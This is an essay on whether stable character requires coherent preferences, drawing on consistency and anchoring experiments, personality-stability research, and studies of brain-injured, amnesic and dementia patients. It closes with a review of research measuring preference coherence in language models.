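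The economist Sydney Afriat's index measures how far we would have to shrink her budgets for the conflict to disappear. Here we would have to shrink them to 80 per cent of their size, so her score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The Dutch panel averaged about 0.88, so a typical member was neither perfectly consistent nor close to random.

A high score doesn't require much thought. Someone who put everything in the blue account in all 25 rounds would score 1. A high score doesn't require lasting preferences either, since she could put everything in the red account next year and score 1 again.

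Choi and colleagues found that the scores did predict wealth outside the experiment. A Dutch person one standard deviation more consistent than another had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The money pump argument would lead us to expect roughly this, although traders aren't actually exploiting Dutch households in the way it describes. The correlation doesn't show whether consistency made people richer, and even if consistency did, the finding would not be evidence about their characters.

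### Sensible prices from an arbitrary start

People can also look more settled than they are. In six experiments reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec gave people an irrelevant number before asking them to value something.

In the first experiment, 55 MBA students looked at wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. There was a real chance that they would have to buy. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Their prices depended heavily on an irrelevant number, yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above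 an ordinary one.

In the second experiment, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones and said how much money they would need to hear it again. Not knowing what keyboards cost might explain the keyboard result, but the scream has no market price, and people had just heard exactly what they were pricing. Some had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents, and others one of 50 cents. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more for longer sounds, with overall averages of 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 for thirty and 66 for a minute. After nine rounds, the gap between the groups showed no sign of narrowing.

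The remaining experiments tested explanations for the gap:

- **Low stakes:** with sounds and payments ten times as large, and social security numbers again supplying the starting figure, people with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and people with low numbers for $3.55.
- **No market:** when people bid against each other, bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups that began with a high figure stayed well above the others.
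- **Belief that the figure was informative:** people who met 10, 50 and then 90 cents, each with a different noise, asked for 45 cents for the last noise, while people who met the same figures in reverse asked for 63. If they had treated the figures as information, the order shouldn't have mattered. The first figure had the most influence.
- **Something odd about money:** people traded a vinegary drink against seconds of noise. Those who first considered one minute of noise would endure up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who first considered three minutes would endure up to 162.

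Ariely and colleagues think that a person's first choice among unfamiliar options is partly arbitrary, and that she then keeps her later choices consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine can hardly offer less for a better one. They point out that a person who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if she had no preferences to begin with.

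This weakens coherence as evidence of a settled character. If one student priced five lengths of noise, her values would be orderly and might look like a lasting fact about her, even though much of that order would have formed only ten minutes earlier. Still, the starting figure mainly changed how people valued the noise in money. It made no detectable difference to where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

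The size of the effect is also in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment on everyday goods in 2012 and found only very weak effects, and none when people priced lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect than the original. It would be rash to conclude that people's prices are generally arbitrary. Still, orderly answers don't have to come from preferences that people had before they were asked.

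### Measuring stability

The choices in these experiments were at most a few weeks apart, and often only minutes. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 adults 39 measures of willingness to take risks, and retested some of them six months later. People's descriptions of how much risk they take were fairly stable, but their behaviour in gambling tasks was much less so. Perhaps people recall years of climbing or speeding when they answer questions about their lives, while a gambling task records only what they did that day.

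Personality researchers mostly rely on questionnaires too, and their usual measure is rank-order stability. They score a group for a trait such as conscientiousness, score the same people again years later, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if everyone keeps their position relative to the others, and around 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second.

In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies of this kind. Over a gap of about seven years, the correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.74 between the ages of fifty and seventy. In 2022 Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues combined 189 newer studies and also found that stability rose in early life, but it increased little after about age 25. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means that two randomly chosen people have about a 77 per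 cent chance of being in the same order seven years later, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The real stability is higher, because errors in the questionnaires lower the correlation.

But a correlation describes a group, so it can be high even when a member's character has changed. Suppose we rank ten colleagues from most to least honest. Ten years later, nine are exactly as honest as before, but the second most honest has begun to falsify her expenses and dropped to seventh. The rank correlation is still 0.82, though nobody who worked with her would say that her character had lasted. Or suppose all ten become much less honest by the same amount. The correlation is then 1, even though all ten have changed.

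To find out whether a person's character has lasted, we need to compare her with her earlier self. Even then, a questionnaire about how tidy or talkative she is mainly measures her dispositional character. Over twelve years, Ruth could give up her vocation and her Sundays with the children and still get the same scores.

### Does the situation explain more?

The psychologist Walter Mischel raised a more basic objection in 1968, that how someone behaves in one situation is a poor guide to how she behaves in another, with correlations seldom much above 0.3. In a 1973 study, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus past a man slumped in a doorway. Sixty-three per cent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a hurry. The philosopher John Doris later argued from such findings that few people have traits like honesty or compassion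 in the usual sense, where the trait holds across all sorts of situations. He allowed that people have narrower traits, such as being honest in exams.

Averaging is part of the answer. If two single acts correlate at 0.3, the averages of two sets of twenty such acts correlate at about 0.9 (20 × 0.3 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.3), because the accidents of each occasion cancel out. What a student does at one doorway is therefore a bad test of whether that student is kind, but it is still surprising that being late mattered so much.

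Mischel came to think that the variation was part of the character. With Yuichi Shoda, he argued that people have "if-then" profiles. One child at a summer camp might lash out when other children tease him but stay calm when an adult tells him off, while another does the reverse. The two would be equally aggressive on average, but anyone who knew them could tell them apart. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright watched children at such a camp for several weeks and found that these profiles were somewhat stable.

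William Fleeson asked people several times a day how they had been behaving. He found that a typical person varied from quiet to outgoing and from careful to careless, over much the same range as everybody else. But how often each person behaved in each of these ways stayed much the same from week to week. He views a trait as a lasting distribution of behaviour.

Both ideas have close parallels in the studies of choice. Agent 2's answers form an if-then profile that is perfectly stable but cyclic. Jim's adviser has the same distribution of rankings every week, though no single ranking lasts from one meeting to the next. If we accept what Mischel, Shoda and Fleeson say about personality, an agent can have dispositional character despite either kind of irregularity, since neither a profile nor a distribution has to contain one lasting order of preference.

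### Both measurements in the same people

If the causal claim is true, people who choose less coherently should have less durable characters. We can't test this with the findings above, because Tversky's students and the people in Roberts and DelVecchio's studies were different people.

The Dutch panel comes closer. In a 2011 working paper, Choi and colleagues report that the link between consistency and wealth hardly changed when they controlled for scores on a standard personality test, so they had both consistency and personality scores for at least some of the same people. But a personality score measures what someone is like when she takes the test. To learn how long she stays that way, we would need to repeat the test over several years, and ideally the budget choices too, in case consistency also changes.

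Even if the least consistent choosers had the least stable personality scores, the reason might only be that some people fill in forms carelessly. Someone who ticks boxes at random lowers her consistency score and makes her personality look unstable, whatever she is like. Asking friends or colleagues to rate her character would avoid this problem, because their ratings don't depend on how carefully she fills in forms.

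## What brain injury, memory loss and dementia show

If a brain injury left someone choosing in cycles but otherwise much the same person, it would show that human beings, at least, can have a settled character without coherent preferences. Phineas Gage's case can't show this, because he seems to have lost both. After an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his head in 1848, his friends said that he was "no longer Gage", and his doctor, John Harlow, called him "capricious and vacillating". In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described another patient, EVR, who would drive along one street for hours trying to decide on a restaurant. It sounds more like he lacked a preference between the restaurants than like his preferences formed a cycle.

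### Choices after frontal damage

Neurologists associate this kind of vacillation with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Activity there rises and falls with how much a person values what she is looking at.

Most early experiments on these patients used gambles, and someone may gamble badly only because she misjudges risks. In 2007 Fellows and Farah instead asked people which option in each pair they preferred, with no chance involved. Patients with ventromedial damage chose in cycles more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) used a consistency test like the one Choi and colleagues gave the Dutch panel. Patients with ventromedial damage failed it more often than people without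 brain damage.

Neither experiment shows whether the patients' preferences were cyclic or only changeable, like those of Jim's adviser. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, suspected that the patients' values fluctuated from one choice to the next. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, applied the test that Dana had helped Regenwetter develop.

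The study included 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 10 with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. In each category, they saw every possible pair of five options 15 times, in two sessions that were on average eight days apart. They saw every possible pair of another ten or eleven options once, as in the earlier studies.

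The single choices roughly reproduced the old result. About 10 per cent of the time, patients with ventromedial damage picked an option they ranked lower overall, compared with 6 per cent for healthy people. But patients with other frontal damage did so 9 per cent of the time, so the ventromedial region may not be special in this respect.

The repeated choices were evidence against cyclic preferences. None of the 13 patients with ventromedial damage exceeded the limits of Regenwetter's test in any category by more than chance would explain, though four of the healthy people did. In a model that Yu and colleagues fitted to the choices and response times, the patients' valuations fluctuated about a third more than those of healthy people. Yu and colleagues conclude that people need this part of the brain for strong and reliable preferences, but not for transitive ones.

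The conclusion is better supported for some patients than for others. When choosing between two artworks, one patient picked the one they ranked higher overall only 53 to 73 per cent of the time. Random choices can also pass the test, so this patient may have had no ranking in mind. Still, the evidence that these patients waver is much stronger than the evidence that their preferences are circular. They are more like Agent 1, whose ranking changes daily, than like Agent 2.

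Other experiments also suggest that patients with ventromedial damage can make bad or odd choices without being incoherent. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a card game in which such patients kept choosing from decks that lost them money, but always preferring a losing deck isn't cyclic. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) reports a betting game in which healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one. The 18 patients in the study, who had damage in or near the ventromedial area, showed less of this bias. A 2023 review, *Economic and social values in the brain*, describes the effects on consistency as small and notes that not every study finds them.

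The same review links ventromedial damage to dramatic changes of personality. The injury can therefore alter both how a person chooses and what she is like, but this doesn't show whether either change causes the other. Perhaps someone becomes unreliable with her friends because her valuations waver, or perhaps the lost tissue had two separate functions.

### Choices after damage to the hippocampus

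Amnesia looks like a more promising case, because a person who can't remember last week may still be kind or stubborn. It often results from damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form and recall memories of events.

*Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (Enkavi, Weber and colleagues, 2017) compared epilepsy patients who had hippocampal damage with healthy people and with patients whose epilepsy came from outside the temporal lobes. The study included the second comparison group because seizures and medication might themselves affect choices. All three groups chose between pairs of familiar chocolate bars and, as a control task, picked the larger of two numbers. The table gives the average share of intransitive choices.

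| Group | People | Chocolate bars | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage | 31 | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| Other epilepsy | 30 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Healthy | 30 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Among the 16 patients with hippocampal damage who had usable brain scans, those with more damage made more intransitive choices, but the group's average rate was far below the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

Enkavi and colleagues think people work out how much they want a bar partly by remembering eating it, so poor access to those memories adds noise. They also considered two simpler explanations. If the patients were inconsistent because they had forgotten their earlier answers, a long delay between related choices should have reduced their consistency more than that of the other groups, and it didn't. The patients might also have been careless, but they took longer over their choices than the other groups.

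The control task was to pick the larger of two numbers, which almost nobody gets wrong, so the patients might have trouble with anything difficult. Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* partly addresses it. Amnesic patients were as quick as healthy people to make judgements about what they saw, but they took almost twice as long to choose between familiar items, and their choices matched their own earlier ratings less well.

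Enkavi and colleagues counted cycles but did not apply Regenwetter's test. They attribute the cycles to noisy valuations, which would make the patients' rankings change from moment to moment without any ranking being cyclic. So hippocampal damage, too, may affect the stability of preferences more than their order.

### Knowing your own traits without memories

The best-known evidence that character survives amnesia comes from W.J., an 18-year-old student who fell and hit her head early in her second term at college. In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) describe testing her five days later. They read her 24 cue words and asked her to recall a personal memory from the past six months for each. She couldn't recall any, while three students without amnesia recalled one for 96 per cent of the cues.

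W.J. then rated how well each of 80 adjectives had described her since she arrived at college. She rated herself again four weeks later, after her memories had returned. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two other women without memory loss. She accepted 19 unflattering descriptions, such as boring and undependable, so she was not just flattering herself. Her ratings of her high-school self correlated less well (0.53) with her later account of herself at college, which suggests she was not only describing the girl she remembered from high school. She therefore seems to have known what she was like at college without recalling anything she had done there.

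Klein and colleagues studied whether knowledge of one's traits depends on memories of particular events, not whether the traits last. W.J.'s boyfriend also rated her, and his ratings agreed with hers about as well as other boyfriends' ratings did with their girlfriends'. But he rated her only once, for the whole time since she came to college, and nobody rated her behavior after the accident specifically. Few people's characters change much in four weeks anyway.

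The case of K.C. shows that a person can know their own traits without having kept their earlier ones. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, he could no longer relive any event from his past. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he had been a thrill-seeking extrovert before the accident and became rather reserved. Endel Tulving asked him twice to rate his own personality, and 78 per cent of his answers were the same both times. His mother's answers about him matched his own 73 per cent of the time. These ratings accurately described his personality after it had changed, although they are sometimes taken as proof that his self survived.

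K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, had the opposite problem. According to *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, the disease changed her personality, but she couldn't update her picture of herself to match. From their self-ratings alone, K.R. might look like the one whose character had lasted.

Self-ratings would be better evidence if patients worked them out from how they feel and react now. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* proposes that they do something like this. W.J.'s first answers would then reflect dispositions she still had, and not just a stored summary of herself, but her results fit either explanation.

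Amnesia seems to spare much of a person's character, but not all of it. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, relatives rated how five patients had changed after damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The relatives had known them for 32 years on average. The patients had mainly become easily overwhelmed and more dependent on others, while patients with ventromedial damage, rated in an earlier study, tended to be more irritable. Becoming dependent may just be a sensible response to a failing memory, but it doesn't explain why the patients also gave more deontological answers to moral dilemmas.

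### Whether relatives still see the same person

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked a much larger group of relatives whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Through online support groups they found 248 people, mostly wives and husbands, who were close to someone with one of three diseases:

- **Frontotemporal dementia** (76 patients) often makes people dishonest, tactless or unfeeling.
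- **Alzheimer's disease** (114 patients) typically begins with memory loss.
- **Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis**, or ALS (58 patients), mainly destroys control of the muscles, so this group served as a comparison.

Each relative reported the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits. They then answered four questions about identity on a scale from 1 to 5, such as how far the patient was "still the same person underneath". The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Relatives reported about the same loss of everyday functioning in all three groups, so the severity of the illnesses doesn't explain the differences.

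Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each change contributed with the others held fixed. Change in moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, had by far the largest effect. A patient whose moral traits had changed by one standard deviation more than another's would score about 0.73 standard deviations higher on perceived change of identity. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15). Amnesia, depression, difficulty with movement, and changes in traits such as humour and curiosity had no detectable effect.

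The finding about amnesia is less certain for the Alzheimer's patients alone. Among them, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, about half that of moral change. Strohminger and Nichols could not distinguish it from zero, but with 114 patients they could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

Each relative also judged both how the patient's character had changed and whether he or she still seemed the same person. A woman whose husband has turned cold may rate him lower for honesty and loyalty, and also call him a stranger, because of that coldness. Strohminger and Nichols tested whether damaged relationships might explain the judgements about identity, and found that this fitted the data less well than the reverse. But the relatives answered only once, about changes that had begun eight years earlier on average, so the order of events is hard to establish.

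Relatives and patients don't always agree about the patient's personality. *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status* (Tolea and Galvin, 2020) compared their descriptions in 79 pairs, most of them including someone with dementia or milder impairment. Agreement was 0.49 for agreeableness and 0.43 for openness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Relatives often describe the patient as she was before the illness, while patients may describe themselves as they are now.

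A husband who calls his wife a stranger means, like the friends of Baffles, that she is a different sort of person. His answer is evidence mainly about her dispositional character. He can see that she has become tactless, but he can't tell as easily whether she still disapproves of tactlessness.

### Valuing things without planning a life

Suppose Ruth, the surgeon who could never choose between her vocation and her children, develops Alzheimer's at eighty. She can't follow a policy of alternating years because she doesn't know what year it is. But when another resident of her care home cries out, she goes to him at once, and she is upset with herself if a nurse gets there first.

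The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have doubted that Ruth still has the important kind of values. He distinguished the wish for pleasant experiences from "critical interests", which concern what makes a life good. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks whether we should treat demented patients in the way that would make their lives better as a whole. Patients who have lost all sense of that whole seem unable to form new critical interests, and Dworkin concluded that the wishes they expressed before their illness should govern their care.

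Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of this but rejects the premise about what patients can no longer do. She argues that a person values something if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or if her self-respect depends on living up to it, even if she can't grasp her life as a whole. Many people with Alzheimer's meet this standard well into the illness, though they need help to turn their values into plans. Ruth meets it when she is ashamed of arriving late.

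Jaworska was writing about how to treat patients, not about whether character lasts, and a patient who can value something today may value something else tomorrow. But Ruth's concern for the sick is the one she has had all her working life. She still holds her earlier standpoint, even though she can't take it up by remembering it, as Ferrero's agents might.

If this is right, endorsed character can survive the loss of the plans and policies that Bratman relies on. We don't know whether it can also survive the loss of coherent preferences, since Jaworska's argument does not depend on how her patients rank things. Ruth, for example, might consistently put a crying neighbour before her lunch.

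### What would separate the two

Neuropsychologists are wary of inferring much from one group of patients who fail one test and pass another. The hippocampal patients did badly with chocolate bars and well with numbers, but the numbers were easier. A double dissociation, in which a second group has the opposite pattern, is stronger evidence because difficulty can't explain both patterns. Here it would require some patients with incoherent preferences and an unchanged character, and others with coherent preferences and a changed character.

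Only the first group would show that an agent can have a settled character without coherent preferences. The second would show that coherent preferences are not enough for a settled character. It would also rule out the possibility that tests of choice are simply more sensitive to brain damage than tests of character.

Frontotemporal dementia may belong to the second group. Relatives saw the most change in patients with this disease, yet *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports that these patients avoid a famous inconsistency. In the usual version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance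 of $5 million, and many take the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each option, so anyone who preferred the certain million should prefer the 11 per cent chance.

The researchers suspected that healthy people take the certain million because they fear the regret they would feel if they ended up with nothing. A patient may therefore be more consistent because the disease has dulled an emotion, which would itself be a change of character. However, the paradox concerns a separate condition on preferences between gambles, so avoiding it does not prove that a patient's preferences are transitive or complete.

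Amnesia is the candidate for the first group, but the evidence on choice and character comes from different people. W.J. wasn't among the patients who chose between chocolate bars in Enkavi and colleagues' study. Nobody asked those patients' families whether the patients had changed, and Strohminger and Nichols didn't test how consistently anyone chose. Among the studies of choice, Yu's comes closest to what is needed because it distinguishes wavering from cycling and compares two kinds of frontal damage, but it doesn't measure character. Among the studies of character, the one on moral dilemmas comes closest because it uses the same scale for hippocampal and ventromedial patients, but it includes only five hippocampal patients and doesn't test transitivity.

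Planned surgery would offer a better chance, because researchers could test people before the operation and again a year or two afterwards. Surgeons sometimes remove part of the temporal lobe to stop epileptic seizures, and six of Yu's 13 ventromedial patients had had tumours removed. Researchers would need to repeat each choice many times within a session, to tell a cycle from a change of mind, and to get character ratings from relatives who didn't know the results. They would also need to ask about more than chocolate, because nobody would expect Ruth to stop caring about her patients if her taste in chocolate became cyclic. It would be more telling if, after the operation, she preferred her vocation to her children, her children to her marriage, and her marriage to her vocation, and her family still recognised her as the same person.

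## Whether language models have coherent preferences

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times, far more than a patient would tolerate. People may give consistent answers only because they remember what they said before, as the students who priced wine and keyboards may have done. Researchers can rule out this explanation for a model by asking each question in a fresh conversation, so that it has no record of its earlier answers.

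### Asking a model what it prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out a method that several later studies have adopted. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed a model two at a time. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and required it to reply with only "A" or "B". This format is called forced choice because the model can't answer that it has no view.

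When GPT-4o has no firm preference between two outcomes labelled "A" and "B", it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome that is, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked every question in both orders. They asked it ten times in each order because a model's answers are partly random. If a model picks a kayak over a horse ten times out of ten in one order and six out of ten in the other, it has picked the kayak 80 per cent of the time. If it always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time, which they count as indifference.

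They then look for a utility function that fits these percentages. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), to allow for answers that vary. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1 and the horse 0, and each has a squared spread of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

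Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, focusing on pairs whose utilities seemed close. They held out some of the answers and checked whether the utilities predicted them. This tested whether the utilities did more than redescribe choices already made.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and compared them by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. They repeatedly drew three outcomes at random and estimated the probability that a model's preferences among them were cyclic. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable, and in the largest it was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. They concluded that coherent preferences emerge as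 models grow.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and topic.

Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater completeness. But forced choice can't show that a model's preferences are complete. If Ruth had to answer "A" or "B" about going abroad, she would pick one, and anyone who took her answer for a preference would miss that she had no view. Even if she were asked many times and her answers split evenly, she could be indifferent or have no view.

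The low rate of cycles is also weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. One of the 500 outcomes is an asteroid devastating the Earth, and ranking that below a kayak and a horse takes very little coherence. Three outcomes drawn at random will often differ this much in value, whereas Tversky's gambles produced cycles in people because neighbouring gambles were almost equally good.

### What averaging can hide

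In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. The researchers kept the choices from the two presentation orders separate, which gave one set of choices for each severity level and order, or twelve per model and sixty in all.

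In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fit a single ranking of the seven violations. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce such a fit in about 1 of every 400 sets. But only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required at least 90% of the choices in every pair to follow the ranking, and only 13 passed a test like Regenwetter's, which allows a different transitive ranking on every occasion.

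Reversing the order of the stories changed the results for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, it moved a violation from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. This makes even the 36 successes doubtful, because a model that always chose the first story could still produce a perfectly transitive ranking. If the experimenter listed the seven violations and always showed the one higher on the list first, the model's ranking would match the list, and swapping the stories would reverse it.

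When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But the averaged ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. Averaging can mislead. Suppose a model calls cruelty worse than disloyalty 90 per cent of the time in one order and 30 per cent in the other. The average is 60 per cent, so cruelty ranks as worse, even though the model usually gives the opposite answer in the second order.

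Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders, and they defend this by reporting that the utilities predicted held-back choices much better with averaging than without it. We would expect this if models had steady preferences plus a habit of favouring one letter, since the habit would cancel out. So averaging can reveal a real tendency, but it doesn't show that the model follows that tendency each time someone asks. Wasson and colleagues also averaged over levels of severity, which mixes different questions, and their models had to answer without reasoning first.

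In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that a model may have several preference rankings. They tested seven models with public weights. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car would hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking with random noise added can't explain a cycle like this in a model's usual choices. Such patterns remained when the researchers analysed each wording and option order separately.

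A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the best description of Gemma 4 31B used one ranking, while the best description of DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of nearly five. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models learn incompatible values from the writing of millions of people. If so, a model would resemble Jim's adviser, who has a transitive ranking at every meeting but not always the same one.

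However, several models also needed more than one ranking when asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. That question has a correct answer, so the extra rankings can't reflect different values. They may reflect different rules of thumb, as could some of the moral rankings.

### A hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first when the first gets better. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle. Their instructions for writing ladders include the example of a generator improving from poor quality to excellent. They excluded outcomes that varied only in number, such as sums of money.

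Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked the results. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 put its seven steps in exactly the intended order, preferred the higher step in at least 95 per cent of pairs, and did not find serious flaws in most of the steps. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

Ajayi and colleagues then tested 16 set-ups, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. With reasoning, the model writes out its working before it answers. In the first part, the model chose between steps of the same ladder. In the second, it compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, ten times in each order. That came to about 420,000 questions per set-up.

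Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step. A coherent model should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often as that outcome improves, so the curve should never fall. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity. The following examples, adapted from theirs, show how often each step wins in twenty choices against one statement.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
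|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve that passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Curve that fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because the model chose step 5 over the statement less often than it chose step 4 over the statement. If it also chooses step 5 over step 4, its choices are inconsistent, because it treats step 4 and the statement as equals and prefers step 5 to step 4, yet slightly prefers the statement to step 5.

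Within ladders, the models chose the higher step 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But only 59.5 per cent of their curves passed, with scores ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models therefore nearly always recognised the better version of an outcome when they saw both, but often failed to give it more weight against something else. The high accuracy within ladders is partly due to the checks, which removed ladders whose order was unclear. Confusing ladders are therefore less likely to explain the failures elsewhere.

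### Whether the test is too harsh

A curve fails if it dips at any step. If dips occurred independently at each of the six steps up the ladder, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about one step in twelve was a dip. That rate seems much less serious than the share of failed curves, and it helps explain how the same kind of model can have few cycles on Mazeika's test and fail many curves on this one. Neighbouring steps are close in value, as Tversky's neighbouring gambles were.

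Many dips also involve no cycle. If a model chooses step 4 over the statement 18 times out of 20 and step 5 only 16 times, the curve fails, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the statement.

Chance could cause dips too, though probably far fewer than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a model's true chances of choosing each step were exactly those in the passing row, and its twenty choices were independent. It would have about a 13 per cent chance of a dip between the first two steps alone, and it would fail over the whole ladder more than half the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the models' "temperature" to zero, so that each would nearly always give its most likely answer. A model's answers therefore vary little when it is asked the same question ten times, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

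Two further measures address the objection that the strict monotonicity test is too harsh. The first measures how closely the best-fitting curve that never changes direction matches the actual one. The average was 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit. The second tests for a statistically reliable upward trend, which 77.2 per cent of the curves had. Both confirm that the models respond to how good an outcome is, and that the strict test mostly detects local reversals.

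GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score, 10.1 per cent. It has had no post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues scored it differently from the others, using the probabilities it gave to each answer. An appendix describes its trend as running in the wrong direction, but 87.4 per cent of its curves rose reliably, so small dips seem a likelier explanation for the low score. The other 15 set-ups averaged 62.8 per cent.

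In another respect, the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that chose every version of the generator over a kayak would pass, which is correct if even a poor generator is better than a kayak. But a model that always answered "A" would also pass, because every step would win half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves had a reliable upward trend, so at least 22 per cent of its curves passed without one.

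A flat curve at one half could also indicate a gap, like Ruth's between staying at home and either version of the posting. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4 but chooses each of them over some statement half the time, it may have no view on how they compare with the statement. A model that settled such gaps arbitrarily could even produce a dip without having cyclic preferences, just as Ruth's policy made her choices look cyclic. Ajayi and colleagues describe dips as violations of transitivity, but this is right only if each choice reveals a preference.

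The figure of 59.5 per cent shows that a utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still be wrong about small improvements, but it doesn't mean that two-fifths of the models' values are incoherent.

### Reasoning and scale

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, and raised it most in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

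| Model | Curves that pass without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

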